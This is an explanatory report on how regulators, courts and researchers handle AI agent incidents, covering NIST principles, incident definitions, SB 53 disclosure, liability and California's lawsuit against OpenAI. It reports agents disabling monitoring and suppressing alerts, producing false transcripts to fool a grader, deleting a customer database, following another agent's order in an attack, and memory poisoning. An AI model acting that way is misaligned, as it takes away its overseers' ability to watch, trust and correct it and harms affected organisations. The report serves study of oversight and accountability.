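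According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. It should leave a tamper-evident audit trail that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle, and a practice guide with working examples is still to come. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may also revise its guidance on managing logs.

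### Attack, malfunction or "control incident"?

How an organisation classifies a changed setting affects where it looks for the cause. In *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attack methods, attributes such changes to an adversary who edits an agent's prompt, knowledge sources or tool settings, or turns off the requirement for human approval. The changes outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. This definition is useful for finding attackers, but it would not cover an agent that turned off approvals by itself.

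OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, divides the same events among several categories in its December 2025 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. A planted line in MEMORY.md falls under memory and context poisoning, and misuse of an owner's credentials falls under identity and privilege abuse. A separate category, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended function, whether or not an attacker is still involved.

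In October 2026, the US government added the category "SI control incident", which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines as significant, uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's controls. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

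This definition separates manipulation from other causes of harm but groups accidents with misaligned behaviour, so turning off a log could be a control incident whether the agent did it by accident or because it was misaligned. The definition is also hard to apply to an agent that acts on another agent's order, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face, because that agent had received an instruction but no person had instructed the group.

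The ten practices are voluntary and are mainly meant for companies that train or test advanced agents, though they can also apply to organisations that use such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists several that apply to agents that administer their own machines. Agents should have no access to monitors and logs. After an incident, investigators should preserve rejected tool calls as well as completed ones, check key facts with people, and cross-check the findings with models from a different family. Before restarting the agents, the operator should test whether the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

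According to the National Law Review article, courts are likely to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a company could be judged against a voluntary document it never agreed to follow.

### What must developers disclose?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on companies that train the models that require the most computing power. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months.

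Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns serious harm, such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control, but it also covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

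Whether the false transcripts at OpenAI met this definition is debatable. They were deceptive, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, mostly with small trials, and a lawyer could dispute that this raised the risk of catastrophe. A definition covering any uninstructed change to monitoring or logs would be easier to apply but would also produce many reports of ordinary maintenance.

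Companies' own frameworks treat the danger unevenly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed "undermining safeguards" as an area for research, without the capability thresholds it set for biological and cyber risks. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 went further and described a level of reasoning at which the company could no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control, and proposed automated monitoring as an initial response. Companies can rewrite these documents, but under SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

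### Who is liable for the damage?

After an accident like the PocketOS deletion, an injured customer could blame the owner (PocketOS), the harness maker (Cursor) or the provider (Anthropic).

The argument for holding the owner liable is that the owner decides to use an agent, sets its permissions, benefits from its work and can switch it off. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But an owner can't inspect a model's training, and a small firm may be unable to pay for the damage.

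Shapira and colleagues point out that while the owner shapes an agent's behaviour through instructions, tools and permissions, the provider also shapes it through training and system-level limits. Only the provider can correct a dangerous tendency in the model for all its customers. But it usually can't see what access each owner has granted, so making it pay for every accident would include those caused by owners' carelessness.

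The harness maker chooses the defaults, such as whether commands need approval and whether the agent can edit its own settings. A safer default can protect thousands of owners who never read the manual. But many harnesses are free, and volunteers might stop publishing them if they had to pay for a user's lost database.

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive settles some of this for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale when deciding whether it was defective. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep good logs. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside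 a commercial activity, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. PocketOS's customers would therefore have had to rely on contracts or ordinary negligence law.

In those cases, the fairest starting point is to find which party could most easily have prevented the failure. The owner would then be responsible for a token with too many permissions, the harness maker for an unsafe default, and the provider for a model that violates a clear prohibition. This is much harder when the agent can edit its settings and logs, because a court may be unable to tell whether a setting was the maker's default, the owner's choice or the agent's edit.

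### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco. OpenAI trained the models, controlled the harness and ran the test machines involved, so the suit does not have to divide the blame between an owner, a provider and a harness maker. Three months earlier, a coalition of 15 states had demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

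IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second alleges that unsafe training and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Neither claim requires the state to prove that an agent intended anything. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, California argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

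The state also relies on OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit cites OpenAI's admission in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That goes beyond what the agents are known to have done in July.

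California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the other remedies are likely to matter more. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, monitor its agents and secure its test environments.

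OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The argument about other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that the company took as much care as its competitors, but it could also hurt, because a problem the whole industry knew about is easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

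### Who should investigate?

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it may take years and focuses on legal fault. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a separate process for finding technical causes. Under the proposal, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log every incident of misbehaviour and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

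METR wants those researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests retraining models without particular parts of the data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to come first to establish the basic facts.

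The investigation by Wijk and colleagues fell well short of this, mainly because its scope and access were limited. There are sound arguments on both sides about whether such an inquiry should count as independent. Some critics argued that it should not, because investigators who depend on a company for access have a reason not to offend it. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its data proved insufficient, and that the public learned far more than it would have from the company alone.

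Several critics wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board leads its own inquiries and can compel companies to produce evidence, while manufacturers contribute technical knowledge. Suits for damages cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. An equivalent for AI would need staff who can analyse unreleased models. It would also need strong security, since a leak could expose trade secrets or dangerous capabilities.

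For now, the legal incentives partly favour secrecy. The National Law Review article advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings keep whatever legal protection is available. The federal practices, which are voluntary, recommend working with independent auditors. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the state but does not require them to let anyone else investigate.
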